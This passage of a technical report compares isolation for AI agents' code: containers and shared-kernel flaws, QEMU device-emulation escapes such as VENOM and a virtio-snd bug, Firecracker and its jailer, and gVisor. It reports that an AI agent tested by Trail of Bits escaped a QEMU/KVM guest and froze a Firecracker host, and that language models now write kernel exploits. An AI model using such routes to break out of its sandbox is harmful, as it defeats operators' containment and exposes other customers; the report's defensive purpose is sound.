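The higher rewards suggest that Google expects exploits to be harder without user namespaces. They are a poor measure of how much harder, because Google chooses the amounts and may pay more for research that interests it. They also don't show how much time an attacker spends or how many attempts fail. Even if the difference of $10,000 to $20,000 accurately measured the added cost of an exploit, an attacker who could reach many customers' data on one host might consider it a small expense.

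AI tools are probably lowering the cost as well. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes an automated system that uses a language model to find flaws and write exploits for them. Nebusec says it has found more than 300 bugs in the Linux kernel and earned more than $100,000 in bounties for kernel and Chrome flaws. One of the kernel flaws earned $10,500 in spring 2026, matching the lower reward in the older rules, so that rate may still apply.

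For comparison, ShivamNayak11 puts Google's reward for escaping a virtual machine through KVM at $250,000. The gap between the rewards is a rough guide at best, for the same reasons, but Google evidently considers the KVM boundary much harder to break than the kernel that containers share.

### Why the number of kernel CVEs is a poor guide

Linux had 2,308 CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than any other vendor, according to figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing*. The security company Depthfirst had counted 5,976 for the year by late September, Cybernews reports. The number per kernel release has also risen. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルで修正される脆弱性が急増、1リリース2000件に迫る* (2026) gives about 500 for each release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,250 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2, and links the increase to AI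 tools that search the kernel's 40 million lines of source code.

Most of these entries are not working container escapes. The kernel team assigns a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, because a mistake in the kernel can matter under some conditions even if nobody knows how to exploit it. Many of the flaws are minor or are in old drivers that a given host never uses. Comparing CVE counts with those of other vendors is also misleading. Kroah-Hartman says that companies such as Apple and Microsoft report only the flaws they rate as high, whereas an open-source project has to report nearly everything because it cannot know how people will use its code.

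The date of a CVE entry is a poor guide to when the danger arose. In July, the kernel team published 432 CVEs in 31 hours. *За 31 час разработчики Linux опубликовали 432 сообщения об уязвимостях ядра* (2026) reports Kroah-Hartman's explanation that conferences and holidays had delayed review of the entries for weeks. He cleared much of the backlog over a weekend.

The CVE count can also miss the flaws that matter most, such as zero-days, because CVEs are usually assigned automatically after a fix has reached a stable kernel. SANS recorded that Dirty Frag had no CVE when Kim disclosed it, because the details had leaked before anyone could assign one. The list of successful kernelCTF submissions is much shorter but a better guide to exploitability, since a researcher has made each exploit work.

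The volume is still a problem for operators. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, argued after the July batch that reviewing each kernel flaw separately had become impractical. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that he suggested updating all machines weekly, which he admits is difficult for organisations with long testing procedures. A smaller kernel sometimes makes the decision easier, because a flaw in code the host doesn't contain needs no urgent update.

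### Are containers still a security boundary?

Depthfirst used its count to support the claim that "Containers are no longer a security boundary." Its better arguments are that distributions are slow to deliver fixes and that AI models can now write an exploit soon after a flaw becomes public. *Do Containers Still Contain?* similarly argues that few people could write a container escape when it took a skilled professional a good deal of time, and that language models are removing that limit. The results from SandboxEscapeBench are consistent with this.

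Red Hat, which sells the container platform OpenShift, has published the most detailed case for hardened containers. In early May, Red Hat (2026) ran Copy Fail on a vulnerable OpenShift host. The tester became root inside the container within seconds, then tried to enter the host's namespaces, change to its filesystem and load kernel modules. All of these attempts failed because the container's root had almost no capabilities outside its own user namespace. The tester cautioned that a container an administrator deployed with looser settings might behave differently.

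Later that month, the same tester tried Fragnesia on OpenShift 4.21.15, again with a vulnerable kernel. With default settings, the container could not create a user namespace, so the exploit failed. It also failed when the container ran as root. The tester then made the container privileged and removed its seccomp filter. This let the container create a user namespace, but SELinux, a set of kernel rules on what each process may access, blocked the next step. Red Hat argues that overlapping controls like these protect a host even after an operator has relaxed some of them.

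The default-settings result shows convincingly that a vulnerable kernel does not always mean an exploitable container. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Red Hat's attempts to escape with Copy Fail all relied on root's privileges, whereas the route Im published two weeks later works through the shared page cache and doesn't depend on them. The privileged Fragnesia test is also incomplete, because a privileged container normally holds CAP_NET_ADMIN already and could try to reach the ESP code without creating a namespace. Such a container can often access the host's devices too, in which case it needs no kernel flaw to escape.

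The kernel enforces seccomp, SELinux and namespaces, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel through a flaw can disable all three. Hardening helps only if it stops the attack before that point. It stopped Fragnesia on OpenShift, and a stricter socket filter would have stopped Copy Fail, but nobody can choose settings in advance that cover every flaw in a shared kernel.

Depthfirst's claim is therefore too broad for containers in general, but about right as advice for hosts that run agents' code. A hardened container may be enough for an operator who runs only their own agents, keeps nothing valuable on the host and installs kernel updates quickly. A company that runs code for unrelated customers should separate those customers with virtual machines or userspace kernels. The choice of virtual machine also matters, because the agent that Trail of Bits tested broke out of one built on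 QEMU and KVM.

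## QEMU: emulated devices as a way into the host

Both escapes that Trail of Bits' agent completed used flaws in host software that imitates hardware for the guest or carries the guest's network traffic. QEMU contains a great deal of such software. Hajnoczi and Oleinik (2019) note in *Fuzzing QEMU Device Emulation* that QEMU can imitate many network cards, disk controllers and other devices.

### How the guest's bytes reach host code

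A driver operates a real device by writing to its registers, which are numbered locations that the hardware monitors. In a virtual machine, no hardware monitors the register, so the guest's write causes a VM exit, and KVM passes the value to a QEMU function for that device. The function does what the real device would have done.

Virtio devices take their requests from queues in shared memory. A request can describe several blocks of data and their lengths, and QEMU has to check those lengths against the size of the memory it has set aside.

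With either method, the host code is a parser, meaning it interprets bytes according to a format. An attacker who is root in the guest can replace the normal driver, then send commands in an order that no real driver would use or give lengths that don't match the data. QEMU's device code is mostly in C, which doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer, so a single missing check can let the guest overwrite QEMU's memory.

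Every kind of device has its own commands and parser, so each one an operator attaches gives the attacker more code to attack. Bulekov and Das attribute about 500,000 of QEMU's 1.7 million lines of code to virtual devices (*Virtual Device Fuzzing in QEMU*, 2020). A guest can normally reach only the devices in its configuration, which are a small part of that total, though the configuration doesn't always have the effect the operator expects.

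### VENOM: a flaw in the virtual floppy controller

VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) is a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. It dates from 2004, but Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike discovered it only in 2015, when almost no guest needed a floppy drive.

CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* traces the flaw to a position counter. The guest sends bytes to the controller one at a time, and QEMU stores them in a 512-byte buffer while counting how many have arrived. The first byte selects one of 32 commands, each with a fixed number of further bytes. When a command finishes, QEMU should reset the counter to zero so that the next command starts at the beginning of the buffer. It did this immediately for 30 of the commands, but for the other two the guest could delay or avoid the reset and keep sending bytes, which QEMU then wrote into the memory after the buffer.

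According to Red Hat's *VENOM*, an attacker needs root or another privileged account to send commands to the controller on Linux, but can do so from virtually any account on Windows. Red Hat suggested not giving untrusted users administrator rights inside guests. This doesn't help with AI agents, which often have those rights already.

A successful attack would run code on the host with the privileges of the QEMU process. Matousek (2015), in *VENOM, don't get bitten*, thought this was possible but had not seen a working exploit. SecurityWeek reported that CrowdStrike knew of no real attacks. VENOM is therefore better evidence of how long an unneeded parser can expose a host than of how often attackers exploit one.

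Operators can also underestimate patch lag if they treat a host as patched once the new package is installed. For this fix, Red Hat warned that installation was not enough, because a running guest continues to use the old QEMU program even after the guest restarts. Operators had to power each guest off and start it again, or move it to an updated host. A long-running sandbox stays vulnerable until then.

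### Switching a device off and leaving it out

Removing the floppy drive from a guest's configuration did not remove the VENOM vulnerability, which was in the floppy controller. QEMU created the controller as a separate device for every guest with an ordinary PC processor, and Red Hat stated that users could not remove or disable it.

The Xen hypervisor, which also uses QEMU to emulate PC hardware, tried to disable the floppy drive by default. Dunlap (2015) explains in *Xen Security Advisory 133 (CVE-2015-3456)* that a QEMU bug left the drive only partly disabled, and the remaining part was enough for the attack.

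QEMU's developers then changed the default for q35, one of the PC models, or machine types, that QEMU can imitate. Newer versions of q35 include the floppy controller only if the user asks for a floppy drive. Ersek (2015), in *tighten conditions for board-implied FDC in pc-q35-rhel7.2.0+*, records how Red Hat's engineers tested their version of the change. The controller was gone from the new q35 type but still present in the older q35 type and in another PC type, i440fx.

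Red Hat went further in version 8 of its Linux distribution, where the new machine types refuse a floppy device even when users request one. The floppy code remains because older machine types need it. Armbruster (2019), in *Restrict floppy device to RHEL-7 machine types*, writes that an earlier attempt to drop floppies failed because a Red Hat product still used them to install Windows. Reis, in *QEMU*, later asked Red Hat to disable the floppy driver in version 9, but the change missed the release and the company only discouraged the driver's use.

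| State of the floppy controller | Can the guest reach its code? | What would expose the code again |
|---|---|---|
| No drive configured, before the 2015 fix | Yes | It is already exposed |
| Off by default | No | A request for a floppy drive, or an older machine type |
| Refused by the machine type | No | An older machine type |
| Left out of the program | No | Installing a different build of QEMU |

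Switching a device off correctly gives an operator the same protection as leaving its code out, as long as the setting works and nobody changes it. Leaving the code out also protects against mistakes. The difference mattered again in 2021, when *CVE-2021-20196 QEMU* (Pandit, 2021) recorded another flaw in the floppy controller. The flaw was minor and could crash the guest, but Red Hat still had to track and fix it.

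Xen's paravirtualised guests use simple drivers designed for Xen instead of emulated PC hardware. According to the Xen Project's *Privilege escalation via emulated floppy disk drive* (2015), systems that ran only these guests on ordinary PC processors were not vulnerable to VENOM, so their operators had no urgent need to patch for it.

### The 2026 escape through a virtual sound card

Virtio devices are simpler than emulated versions of old PC hardware, but they also contain parsers. *From virtio-snd 0-day to hypervisor escape*, by Mišetić, describes how researchers at the security company OtterSec escaped from QEMU through virtio-snd, a virtual sound card. They chose it because it seemed to have received less scrutiny than other devices.

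The researchers found three related bugs in the code that passes recorded sound from the host to the guest, all involving sizes that the guest supplies. In the most useful one, QEMU allocated a buffer of one size but used a different guest-supplied number to decide how much sound to write into it. The attacker could not choose the bytes that ran past the end, because they were sound from the host. The team still turned the bug into a reliable escape that started a calculator program on the host. Mišetić notes that people often dismiss such bugs as mere crashes.

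The attack works only if the operator has attached the sound card, which an agent that writes and runs code seldom needs. The exploit also used virtio-9p, a device that shares a host folder with the guest, which the researchers switched on themselves. Virtio-9p gave the guest a convenient way to arrange QEMU's memory before using the flaw in the sound card. The exploit needed no flaw in virtio-9p, so an extra device can help an attacker even if its own code is correct. An agent's sandbox is much more likely to have shared folders than a sound card.

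The last precondition is a recent version of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The attack looked very unreliable on version 2.40, but version 2.43 performs fewer checks when a program frees memory. The newer library made a flaw in another program easier to exploit, though updates are still worth installing.

The bugs had been in QEMU for more than two years, and its developers fixed them the same week OtterSec found them. Only operators whose virtual machines had an emulated sound card needed to wait for the fix to reach their own build of QEMU.

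### Emulated network code

A sandbox usually needs a network connection, and providing one through Slirp adds another parser. Slirp reads the guest's raw packets inside an ordinary host process, then sends their contents through the host's normal network functions. This makes the traffic look like the host's own, an arrangement called NAT, and needs no special privileges. QEMU and VirtualBox, a VMM popular on desktop computers, each have their own modified version of Slirp. QEMU's is libslirp, the library in which Trail of Bits' agent found a way out of the guest.

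In December 2025, Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, published an account of an escape through VirtualBox's version (CVE-2017-3558). The account is mostly a draft from 2017, and the flaw does not affect QEMU. The escape requires the guest to use NAT networking.

Every internet packet includes a field that states its length. VirtualBox already had a count of the bytes received, but two lines of code replaced that count with the unchecked length from the packet. All the later safety checks compared the data with this number, which the guest had chosen, so they were useless. VirtualBox's developers had added a comment that the two lines were probably a leftover and could be removed. The described escape gives the attacker control of the VirtualBox process, but not of the host kernel.

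According to the Project Zero author, the relevant code seems to have changed little since 2017, and a similar bug would probably still be exploitable. An operator can avoid Slirp by connecting the guest to a TAP device, but then the host kernel's network code handles the guest's packets instead.

### How many hypervisor flaws are in device emulation?

Two studies tried to sort hypervisor flaws by component. For *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (2019), Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "Xen" and "KVM". They found 83 Xen flaws and 20 KVM flaws for 2016 and 2017 and sorted them into 11 functions, such as memory management and networking. Culda's 2025 bachelor's thesis, *A Cross-Hypervisor Analysis of Recurrent Vulnerability Categories in Virtualization Subsystems*, covers 1,536 flaws from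 2009 to 2024 in VMware, Xen, Hyper-V and KVM. Culda considers the result for device emulation consistent with an earlier analysis of 97 flaws in Xen and KVM.

Neither method gives a precise figure for device emulation's share of the flaws. A search for "KVM" misses any flaw whose entry mentions only QEMU, even if it affects KVM hosts. Culda trained a language-processing program on entries labelled by keyword, then used it to sort the flaws. In a test on 107 entries, the program's labels matched the keyword labels 77% of the time, but it found only two-thirds of the 18 device flaws. The keyword for flaws in VM exits and similar control code was "Remote Code Execution", which describes what an attacker can do rather than where the flaw is, so a device flaw with that phrase in its description could easily end up in the wrong category.

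Those errors probably make the device share look too low, but researchers' focus on devices inflates it. Much hypervisor research uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs to trigger bugs, and devices are a convenient target. *Hyper-Cube* (2020), which presents a fuzzer for hypervisors, reports 54 new bugs and 43 CVEs. That is more than twice the number of KVM flaws in the two-year count, although the fuzzer tested several hypervisors. *V-Shuttle* (2021) adds 35 bugs and 17 CVEs in QEMU and VirtualBox devices. If researchers had put the same effort into other components, the device share might look smaller.

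Future CVE counts may also fall without any improvement in the code. Under the policy in QEMU's *Security*, low-severity flaws usually get no CVE, and a crash that only the guest's administrator can cause does not count as a security flaw. The published counts show that device code is a regular source of flaws, but an operator can't use them to work out how much risk removing a particular device would eliminate.

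### The case for QEMU

The large number of devices is also the main reason to use QEMU. Some agents have to test software on Windows or on an old operating system that expects a conventional PC, and a VMM with few devices, such as Firecracker, may not be able to run those systems. Red Hat's trouble with floppies shows that users can depend on even an obsolete device.

QEMU has also had many years of testing. Its developers started fuzzing emulated devices in a student project in 2019, and outside researchers have since built several more powerful tools. *Hyper-Cube* took less than five minutes to rediscover a group of well-known flaws, including VENOM, which had gone unnoticed for 11 years. A flaw that simple would probably not last as long in the same code today. But the scrutiny is uneven. The sound-card bugs remained for two years after this work began, and OtterSec found them by reading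 the code.

An operator can also choose a smaller virtual computer. QEMU offers a reduced machine type called microvm, one of the few types for PC processors that its security policy covers. Choosing it limits what the guest can reach, but the QEMU program on the host may still contain the other devices, as it did with the floppy controller. For the strongest protection, an operator would use a reduced machine type and build QEMU without the unneeded devices.

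The policy applies only when the guest uses hardware virtualisation such as KVM and runs on a listed machine type. QEMU can also run programs for a different kind of processor by translating their instructions, for example to test ARM software on an Intel machine, but its developers say users must not rely on this mode to isolate a guest. They limited the policy to listed machine types because they wanted to let trusted guests use KVM on other types without having to treat every bug there as a security flaw.

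A newer feature makes these limits easier to enforce. Developers can now mark a device as secure, meaning that it is intended to provide a security boundary, and operators can tell QEMU to reject any device without the mark. QEMU still accepts every device by default, so operators who run agents' code should change this setting.

### From the QEMU process to the host

The escapes through the sound card and VirtualBox's network code both left the attacker in an ordinary host process. That is serious because the attacker can then make host system calls that the guest could not. To control the host, the attacker still needs a flaw in the host kernel or a process with too many privileges.

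QEMU's developers recommend several ways to confine the process. It should run under an account without administrator rights. SELinux or AppArmor, which both enforce access rules in the kernel, can restrict it to the guest's own files, and namespaces can hide the rest of the system. A seccomp filter can refuse system calls that QEMU doesn't need. This could have stopped OtterSec's exploit from starting the calculator, though the attacker would still have controlled the QEMU process. A filter that refused AF_ALG sockets would also have stopped an attacker from using Copy Fail as the next step.

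Xen Project's *Hardening Hypervisors Against VENOM-Style Attacks* argues that measures already available in Xen and KVM could have limited the damage from VENOM. Xen can run QEMU in its own small virtual machine, called a stub domain, so that an attacker who took over QEMU would control only that machine. Before VENOM was announced, cloud companies with advance notice were allowed to install the patch on public systems but not to deploy stub domains there, because customers might have noticed the change from inside their guests.

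Confinement depends on how the operator starts QEMU. Management tools such as libvirt set up most of these restrictions, and QEMU itself provides the seccomp filter as an option. A team that starts QEMU from its own script has to set them all up itself. If it runs every customer's virtual machine under the same account and adds no further restrictions, an attacker who escapes into one QEMU process could open the other customers' disk images without exploiting a second flaw.

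## Firecracker: a virtual machine monitor with few devices

An operator who uses QEMU has to choose a small set of devices and confine the process. AWS made most of those choices in advance when it built Firecracker for Lambda. Agache and colleagues started from crosvm, the VMM that Google wrote for Chrome OS, and mainly deleted code, including the USB and graphics drivers and the 9p protocol for sharing folders. By 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU.

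### What the guest can reach

In 2020, Firecracker emulated only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU supported more than 40 devices. The keyboard controller has a single button, which the guest uses to signal a reset, and needs fewer than 50 lines of code. The serial port needs around 250 lines and the virtio disk about 1,400. Firecracker has no floppy controller or sound card, so neither VENOM nor OtterSec's sound-card escape works against it.

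The guest also starts without a BIOS, the firmware that prepares an ordinary PC. Firecracker loads a Linux kernel directly into the guest's memory. The original design also omitted PCI, the standard bus through which a PC finds and configures its devices. Instead, the guest controls each virtio device by reading and writing fixed memory addresses, a method called MMIO.

For security, Agache and colleagues gave the guest a virtual disk rather than access to a host folder. Filesystems are large and complex, and with a virtual disk, the guest's kernel handles the filesystem.

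Every microVM has its own Firecracker process, so a crash in one process stops only one guest. A guest could still slow its neighbours by flooding the disk or the network, so Firecracker gives each device a budget for the number of operations and the amount of data, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the guest's requests wait. This also caps the processor time that the host uses to handle one guest's requests.

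The device list has grown since 2020. Firecracker can now provide a random-number source, a socket for communicating with the host, and a "balloon" that returns unused memory. According to Firecracker's release notes, version 1.14.0 added a memory-like storage device and a device that adds memory to a running guest. Most guests need few of these devices, and a guest can't reach the code for a device that the operator leaves out of its configuration.

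### A new machine for each task

Running a separate virtual machine for every task is practical only if the machines start quickly and use little memory. Firecracker starts a guest's first program in under 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. In AWS's tests, each Firecracker process used about 3 MB of memory beyond the guest's own memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. For 1,000 sandboxes on a host, that overhead adds up to about 3 GB with Firecracker and 131 GB with QEMU.

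These start-up times also depend on the guest kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. AWS recommends a kernel with almost no drivers.

Even 125 milliseconds is too slow for some Lambda requests, so AWS keeps a few microVMs ready. It calculates how many it needs by multiplying the rate at which it creates machines by the time each one takes to create. At eight new machines per second, it needs 8 × 0.125, or one spare. An agent's operator may not need any spares, because a language model often takes longer than 125 milliseconds to produce a response.

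Short-lived machines also help with security. An attacker who gains root in a guest loses it when the task ends, and the next task can start with patched copies of the guest kernel and Firecracker.

### How the jailer confines Firecracker

Firecracker comes with a second program, the jailer, which starts each Firecracker process in its own sandbox. The sandbox is a safeguard in case a flaw lets the guest run code in the VMM.

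The jailer needs root privileges to set up the restrictions. According to Firecracker's documentation, the jailer first checks the paths and sandbox identifier it was given, then closes all open files except standard input, output and error. Closing them prevents leaks like the one in runc in 2024.

Next, the jailer creates a folder for the sandbox and makes it Firecracker's root directory, so the process cannot reach any file outside it by path. According to Agache and colleagues, the folder contains the Firecracker program, a device file for the network interface, the controls for resource limits, and whatever the guest needs, such as its disk image.

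The jailer can also put the process in its own namespaces. It can assign the process to cgroups too, according to *The jailer* (2021), a walkthrough of the program. Finally, it switches from root to an account without administrator rights and starts Firecracker.

Firecracker then applies seccomp filters to its own threads, which run side by side and share the process's memory. Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* distinguishes threads for the operator's commands, for device emulation and for the guest's virtual processors. Each type has its own filter, so a thread that runs guest code doesn't receive permissions that only the command thread needs. In 2020, the filters allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 ioctl commands, most of them for KVM. By comparison, QEMU could need up to 270 system calls.

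Separate filters are useful but are a weaker boundary than separate processes. An attacker who can overwrite memory from one thread may be able to change what another thread does, and so use that thread's permissions.

### After an attacker takes over the process

The table compares a fully configured jailer with a Firecracker process that an operator starts directly.

| What the attacker can use | With the jailer | Without the jailer |
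|---|---|---|
| Host account | An account without administrator rights | The account that started Firecracker, possibly root |
| Files | The guest's disk image and a few others in one folder | Any file that the account and the filter allow |
| Other processes | Hidden | Visible |
| Network interfaces | Those in the sandbox's own namespace | Those of the host |
| System calls | Those the filter allows | Those the filter allows |
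| KVM | Commands the filter allows | Commands the filter allows |

Without the jailer, an attacker may be able to read other customers' disk images immediately. The seccomp filter can allow or refuse the opening of files, but it cannot check file names, so it cannot distinguish one customer's disk image from another's. Only the jailer's folder and account keep them separate.

When the jailer is in use, the attacker has access to the guest's data and a narrow set of host system calls. To go further, they need a flaw in the jailer's restrictions or a flaw in the host kernel that they can reach through those calls or the KVM commands.

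microvm-runtime, a third-party package for starting microVMs, has a comment in its code saying that Firecracker without the jailer has no system-call isolation. This is too pessimistic. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* state that the strictest filter is on by default. But the comment is right that the process otherwise has the full rights of the account that started it.

Some tools don't support the jailer. In July 2026, for example, Crabbox, which can run sandboxes on Firecracker, rejected any configuration that named the jailer. A customer who is told that a sandbox product runs on Firecracker should therefore ask whether it also uses the jailer.

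AWS's January bulletin, *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), describes a serious flaw in the jailer itself that let a user overwrite any file on the host through a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path. A program with root rights can do great damage if it follows a link that someone else planted. The flaw affected version 1.14.0 and all versions up to 1.13.1, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.1 and 1.13.2.

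The attack requires access to the jailer's folder on the host, which code inside a guest doesn't have. AWS's services were safe because they restrict access to that folder, and other operators could do the same with two commands before installing the update. The flaw mainly matters on hosts where less trusted people or programs also have accounts.

### What the operator still has to do

Firecracker's developers highly recommend using the jailer in production, with a dedicated account that has no special rights. They also expect the operator to maintain the host.

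Maintaining the host kernel is the most important of these jobs, because the kernel contains KVM. Firecracker 1.16.0 supports Linux 5.10, 6.1 and 6.18 as host kernels, according to its release notes, but the operator has to install each kernel's security fixes, because updating Firecracker does not update KVM. The kernel flaws that Trail of Bits' agent used to freeze a Firecracker host already had fixes.

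The operator also has to filter the guest's network traffic. Firecracker passes packets to a TAP device on the host, where firewall rules can stop the guest from reaching internal services or other sandboxes. The rules must be on the host because an agent with root access could remove any rules set inside the guest.

A guest can write to the serial port, and Firecracker sends the text to its own standard output. If the operator saves all of this text, the guest could fill the host's disk. Version 1.16.0 introduced an optional limit on the rate of serial output.

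To reduce side channels between guests, Agache and colleagues recommend disabling hyperthreading, turning on the kernel's protections against processor flaws, disabling swap, and avoiding files that several guests share. Operators also need current processor microcode, the updatable code inside the processor, because some protections depend on it.

Firecracker's developers advise against samepage merging, in which the kernel stores identical pages of memory only once. A guest can detect a merged page because writing to it takes longer, and so learn something about another guest's memory. Merging appeals to companies that start thousands of agents from one image, since much of the agents' memory is identical. A June 2026 proposal in Firecracker's code repository would keep merging off by default but let operators turn it on, with a warning about this risk.

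These settings do not close every side channel. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* tested known processor attacks with the recommended protections in place and found that many still leaked data. It concludes that customers depend on the cloud provider to keep up with new attacks. An operator with especially sensitive workloads can give each customer a separate physical machine, but this gives up much of the saving that made microVMs attractive.

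### CVE-2026-5747 and the cost of a faster connection

Firecracker's most serious published flaw of spring 2026 was in its support for PCI, which the original design had left out. Developers added PCI in August 2025 as an optional way for a guest to communicate with its virtio devices. Chalios (2025), who wrote much of the change, gives speed as the reason. Devices signal the guest through interrupts, and PCI supports a more efficient kind called MSI-X. With MMIO, a device has one interrupt line for all its queues. MSI-X can give each queue its own interrupt, so the interrupt shows which queue has new data.

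In AWS's 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest received about 15 gigabits per second over the network, compared with 23 for a QEMU guest and 44 for the host.

The change added about 3,800 lines, or 14%, to the code counted in the project's test coverage. The developers took much of the PCI code from Cloud Hypervisor, a related VMM with more features, and removed parts they did not need.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes the resulting flaw. Before Firecracker activates a virtio device, the guest's driver writes the position and length of each queue into the device's registers. These values should not change after activation, but the PCI code let the guest change them, which could make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. A guest with root privileges could crash its Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host.

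The default MMIO code already enforced the correct order. According to Firecracker's notes for version 1.14.4, the PCI code now also refuses late changes to the queues. The developers had to fix the same problem again because they had added a second route to the same devices.

The flaw affected every version from 1.13.0, the first with PCI, to 1.14.3, as well as 1.15.0. AWS published the fixes in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 on 7 April 2026, almost eight months after the developers merged the PCI code. Anthropic reported the flaw. It did not affect any AWS service.

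Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. (A snapshot is a saved copy of a paused guest that can be resumed later.) The kernel condition offers little protection, because the threat model assumes that an attacker can take control of the guest kernel.

Firecracker leaves PCI off unless the operator passes a command-line option, so most users were never exposed to the flaw. Those who had passed the option could remove it without waiting for an update. AWS warns that going back to MMIO may reduce disk and network speed, but gives no figures. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10, whether or not a host uses PCI.

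Chalios explains that PCI was left off by default because guests need a kernel that supports it, so turning it on for everyone could have broken existing installations. Although security was not the stated reason, the default still worked as a precaution, and leaving any new device off by default is a good rule. For most agents, faster disk access is unlikely to justify the extra exposure. An operator whose agents compile large programs could measure the speed difference before deciding whether to turn PCI on.

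### What memory-safe code prevents

AWS chose Rust for Firecracker in 2017 and gave memory safety as a main reason. Rust prevents buffer overflows and many similar errors. Its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it. If a running program tries to access an item beyond the end of a list, Rust stops the program before it can read or write that memory.

During development of the PCI work, Chalios found places where Firecracker used a queue number from the guest without checking that the queue existed. VENOM was a similar mistake in QEMU's C code, and it let the guest overwrite QEMU's memory. In Firecracker, Rust detected the error and stopped the program with a panic. An attacker who triggers a panic stops only their own sandbox, because no other guest uses that process.

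A VMM cannot consist entirely of code that the compiler checks in this way, because it shares memory with a guest that can change the contents at any moment, and it passes memory addresses to the kernel. Rust requires programmers to put operations that the compiler cannot verify in blocks marked "unsafe", and to make sure themselves that these operations are correct. A write outside a buffer, as in CVE-2026-5747, should be impossible in purely safe Rust, so the flaw must have involved unsafe code. Reviewers can look for the marked blocks, but the code that sets the values used there may be elsewhere and look harmless. In this case, the VMM did not properly check the order of the guest's commands.

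Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors, where the program runs as written but was written wrongly. The jailer's mistake with symbolic links was one. Version 1.14.4 fixed several others, which a guest could trigger. The random-number device could allocate more host memory than the guest had provided for the answer. An oversized request to the balloon could briefly stall all of a guest's devices. A guest could sometimes still use memory after the operator had taken it away. None of the affected devices was on the 2020 list, and operators who had not attached them were not exposed to these bugs.

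Writing Firecracker in Rust does not protect the host kernel, which is mostly written in C and which Firecracker relies on for disks, networking and KVM. The Firecracker escape of autumn 2026 went through the host's network code, and since version 1.13 Firecracker has exposed an additional interrupt device whose code is in KVM. So although a short list of flaws in Firecracker itself is encouraging, it doesn't show how secure the whole host is.

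### What users give up

The missing devices rule out some kinds of work, most clearly direct use of a graphics processor (GPU), which an agent might need to train a model. Scholz, in *Firecracker vs QEMU*, attributes this limit to the lack of PCI. Version 1.13 added PCI support only for virtio devices, so it did not remove the limit.

Direct access would also make Firecracker more expensive to run. AWS saves money by promising its guests more memory and processor time in total than the machine has, up to ten times as much in production, assuming they won't all use it at once. But a host normally has to keep all of a guest's memory in place while a physical device can access it, so AWS couldn't promise the unused part to other guests. An agent that only calls a language model over the network doesn't need a GPU in its sandbox.

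Firecracker also cannot start Windows without major changes. It has no shared folders, so an operator has to move a project's files through a disk image or over the network, which is less convenient than letting the agent work directly in a folder on the host. AWS found that other Linux software ran unchanged unless it needed particular hardware.

Unlike QEMU, Firecracker cannot move a running guest to another host, which can make patching harder. Lambda's sandboxes are short-lived, so they don't need to be moved. For agents that work for days, an operator can take a snapshot, a feature declared ready for general use in version 1.13.0, and resume the guest on a patched host. This interrupts the agent and needs testing beforehand, because the guest may have open network connections that do not survive the move.

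## Attack surface and patch lag in five AI sandbox products

Many operators install a finished sandbox product instead of configuring Firecracker themselves. The product's developers have already chosen the isolation software, its version and its default settings. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five such products on one physical server running Linux 6.8, and created every sandbox with the defaults.

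The component that isolates the code is called the engine. Three of the products use microVMs. e2b uses Firecracker, arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, a VMM written in Rust with more features than Firecracker, and microsandbox uses libkrun, a library that lets a program start a microVM from its own code. Of the other two, gVisor is its own engine, and daytona starts containers with runc.

The researchers compare the products on six measures: how much of the host the sandbox exposes, what it reveals about the host, how much hardening an operator can add, how many flaws the engine has had, how quickly patches arrive, and how thoroughly developers fuzz the engine. They do not combine these into a ranking, because operators have different priorities.

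### How gVisor handles a system call

The Sentry, gVisor's userspace kernel, can handle many system calls without calling the host kernel. If an agent's script requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox. If the script waits for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry manages the exchange but may make a host system call to pause a thread until the data arrives. gVisor's developers use similar examples to explain that the sandbox's calls and the Sentry's host calls do not match one to one.

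The Gofer, the helper process that opens host files, has slightly more privileges than the Sentry. Beyond files and packets, the Sentry mostly needs the host to manage timers and coordinate threads.

gVisor can intercept calls in two ways. The default, Systrap, uses the kernel's seccomp feature to catch each call instead of refusing it. This works without virtualisation hardware, so an operator can run gVisor inside a rented virtual machine. The alternative uses KVM. The two are interchangeable for an administrator but rely on different parts of the host kernel, so an operator who is worried about flaws in KVM has a reason to stay with Systrap.

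gVisor's developers write the Sentry in Go, which prevents most memory errors. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, they keep code that bypasses Go's memory protections in separately named files and allow no C code in the Sentry, which makes risky code easier to find and review.

### What gVisor costs in compatibility and speed

A program running in gVisor can use only the kernel features that the Sentry reimplements. In the five-product test, gVisor returned a "not implemented" error for io_uring and for userfaultfd, which lets a program handle its own memory faults. Some programs can fall back on older calls, but others fail. gVisor's developers also deliberately omit many specialised device commands. An agent that writes and tests ordinary software will probably meet few of these gaps, but one that develops kernel modules needs a virtual machine.

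How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown in reading and writing memory once the Sentry has set it up. System calls are slower. Edera, which sells a competing sandbox, cites a 2019 study that found them 2 to 11 times slower than normal, but acknowledges that gVisor has since replaced its interception method, ptrace, with Systrap.

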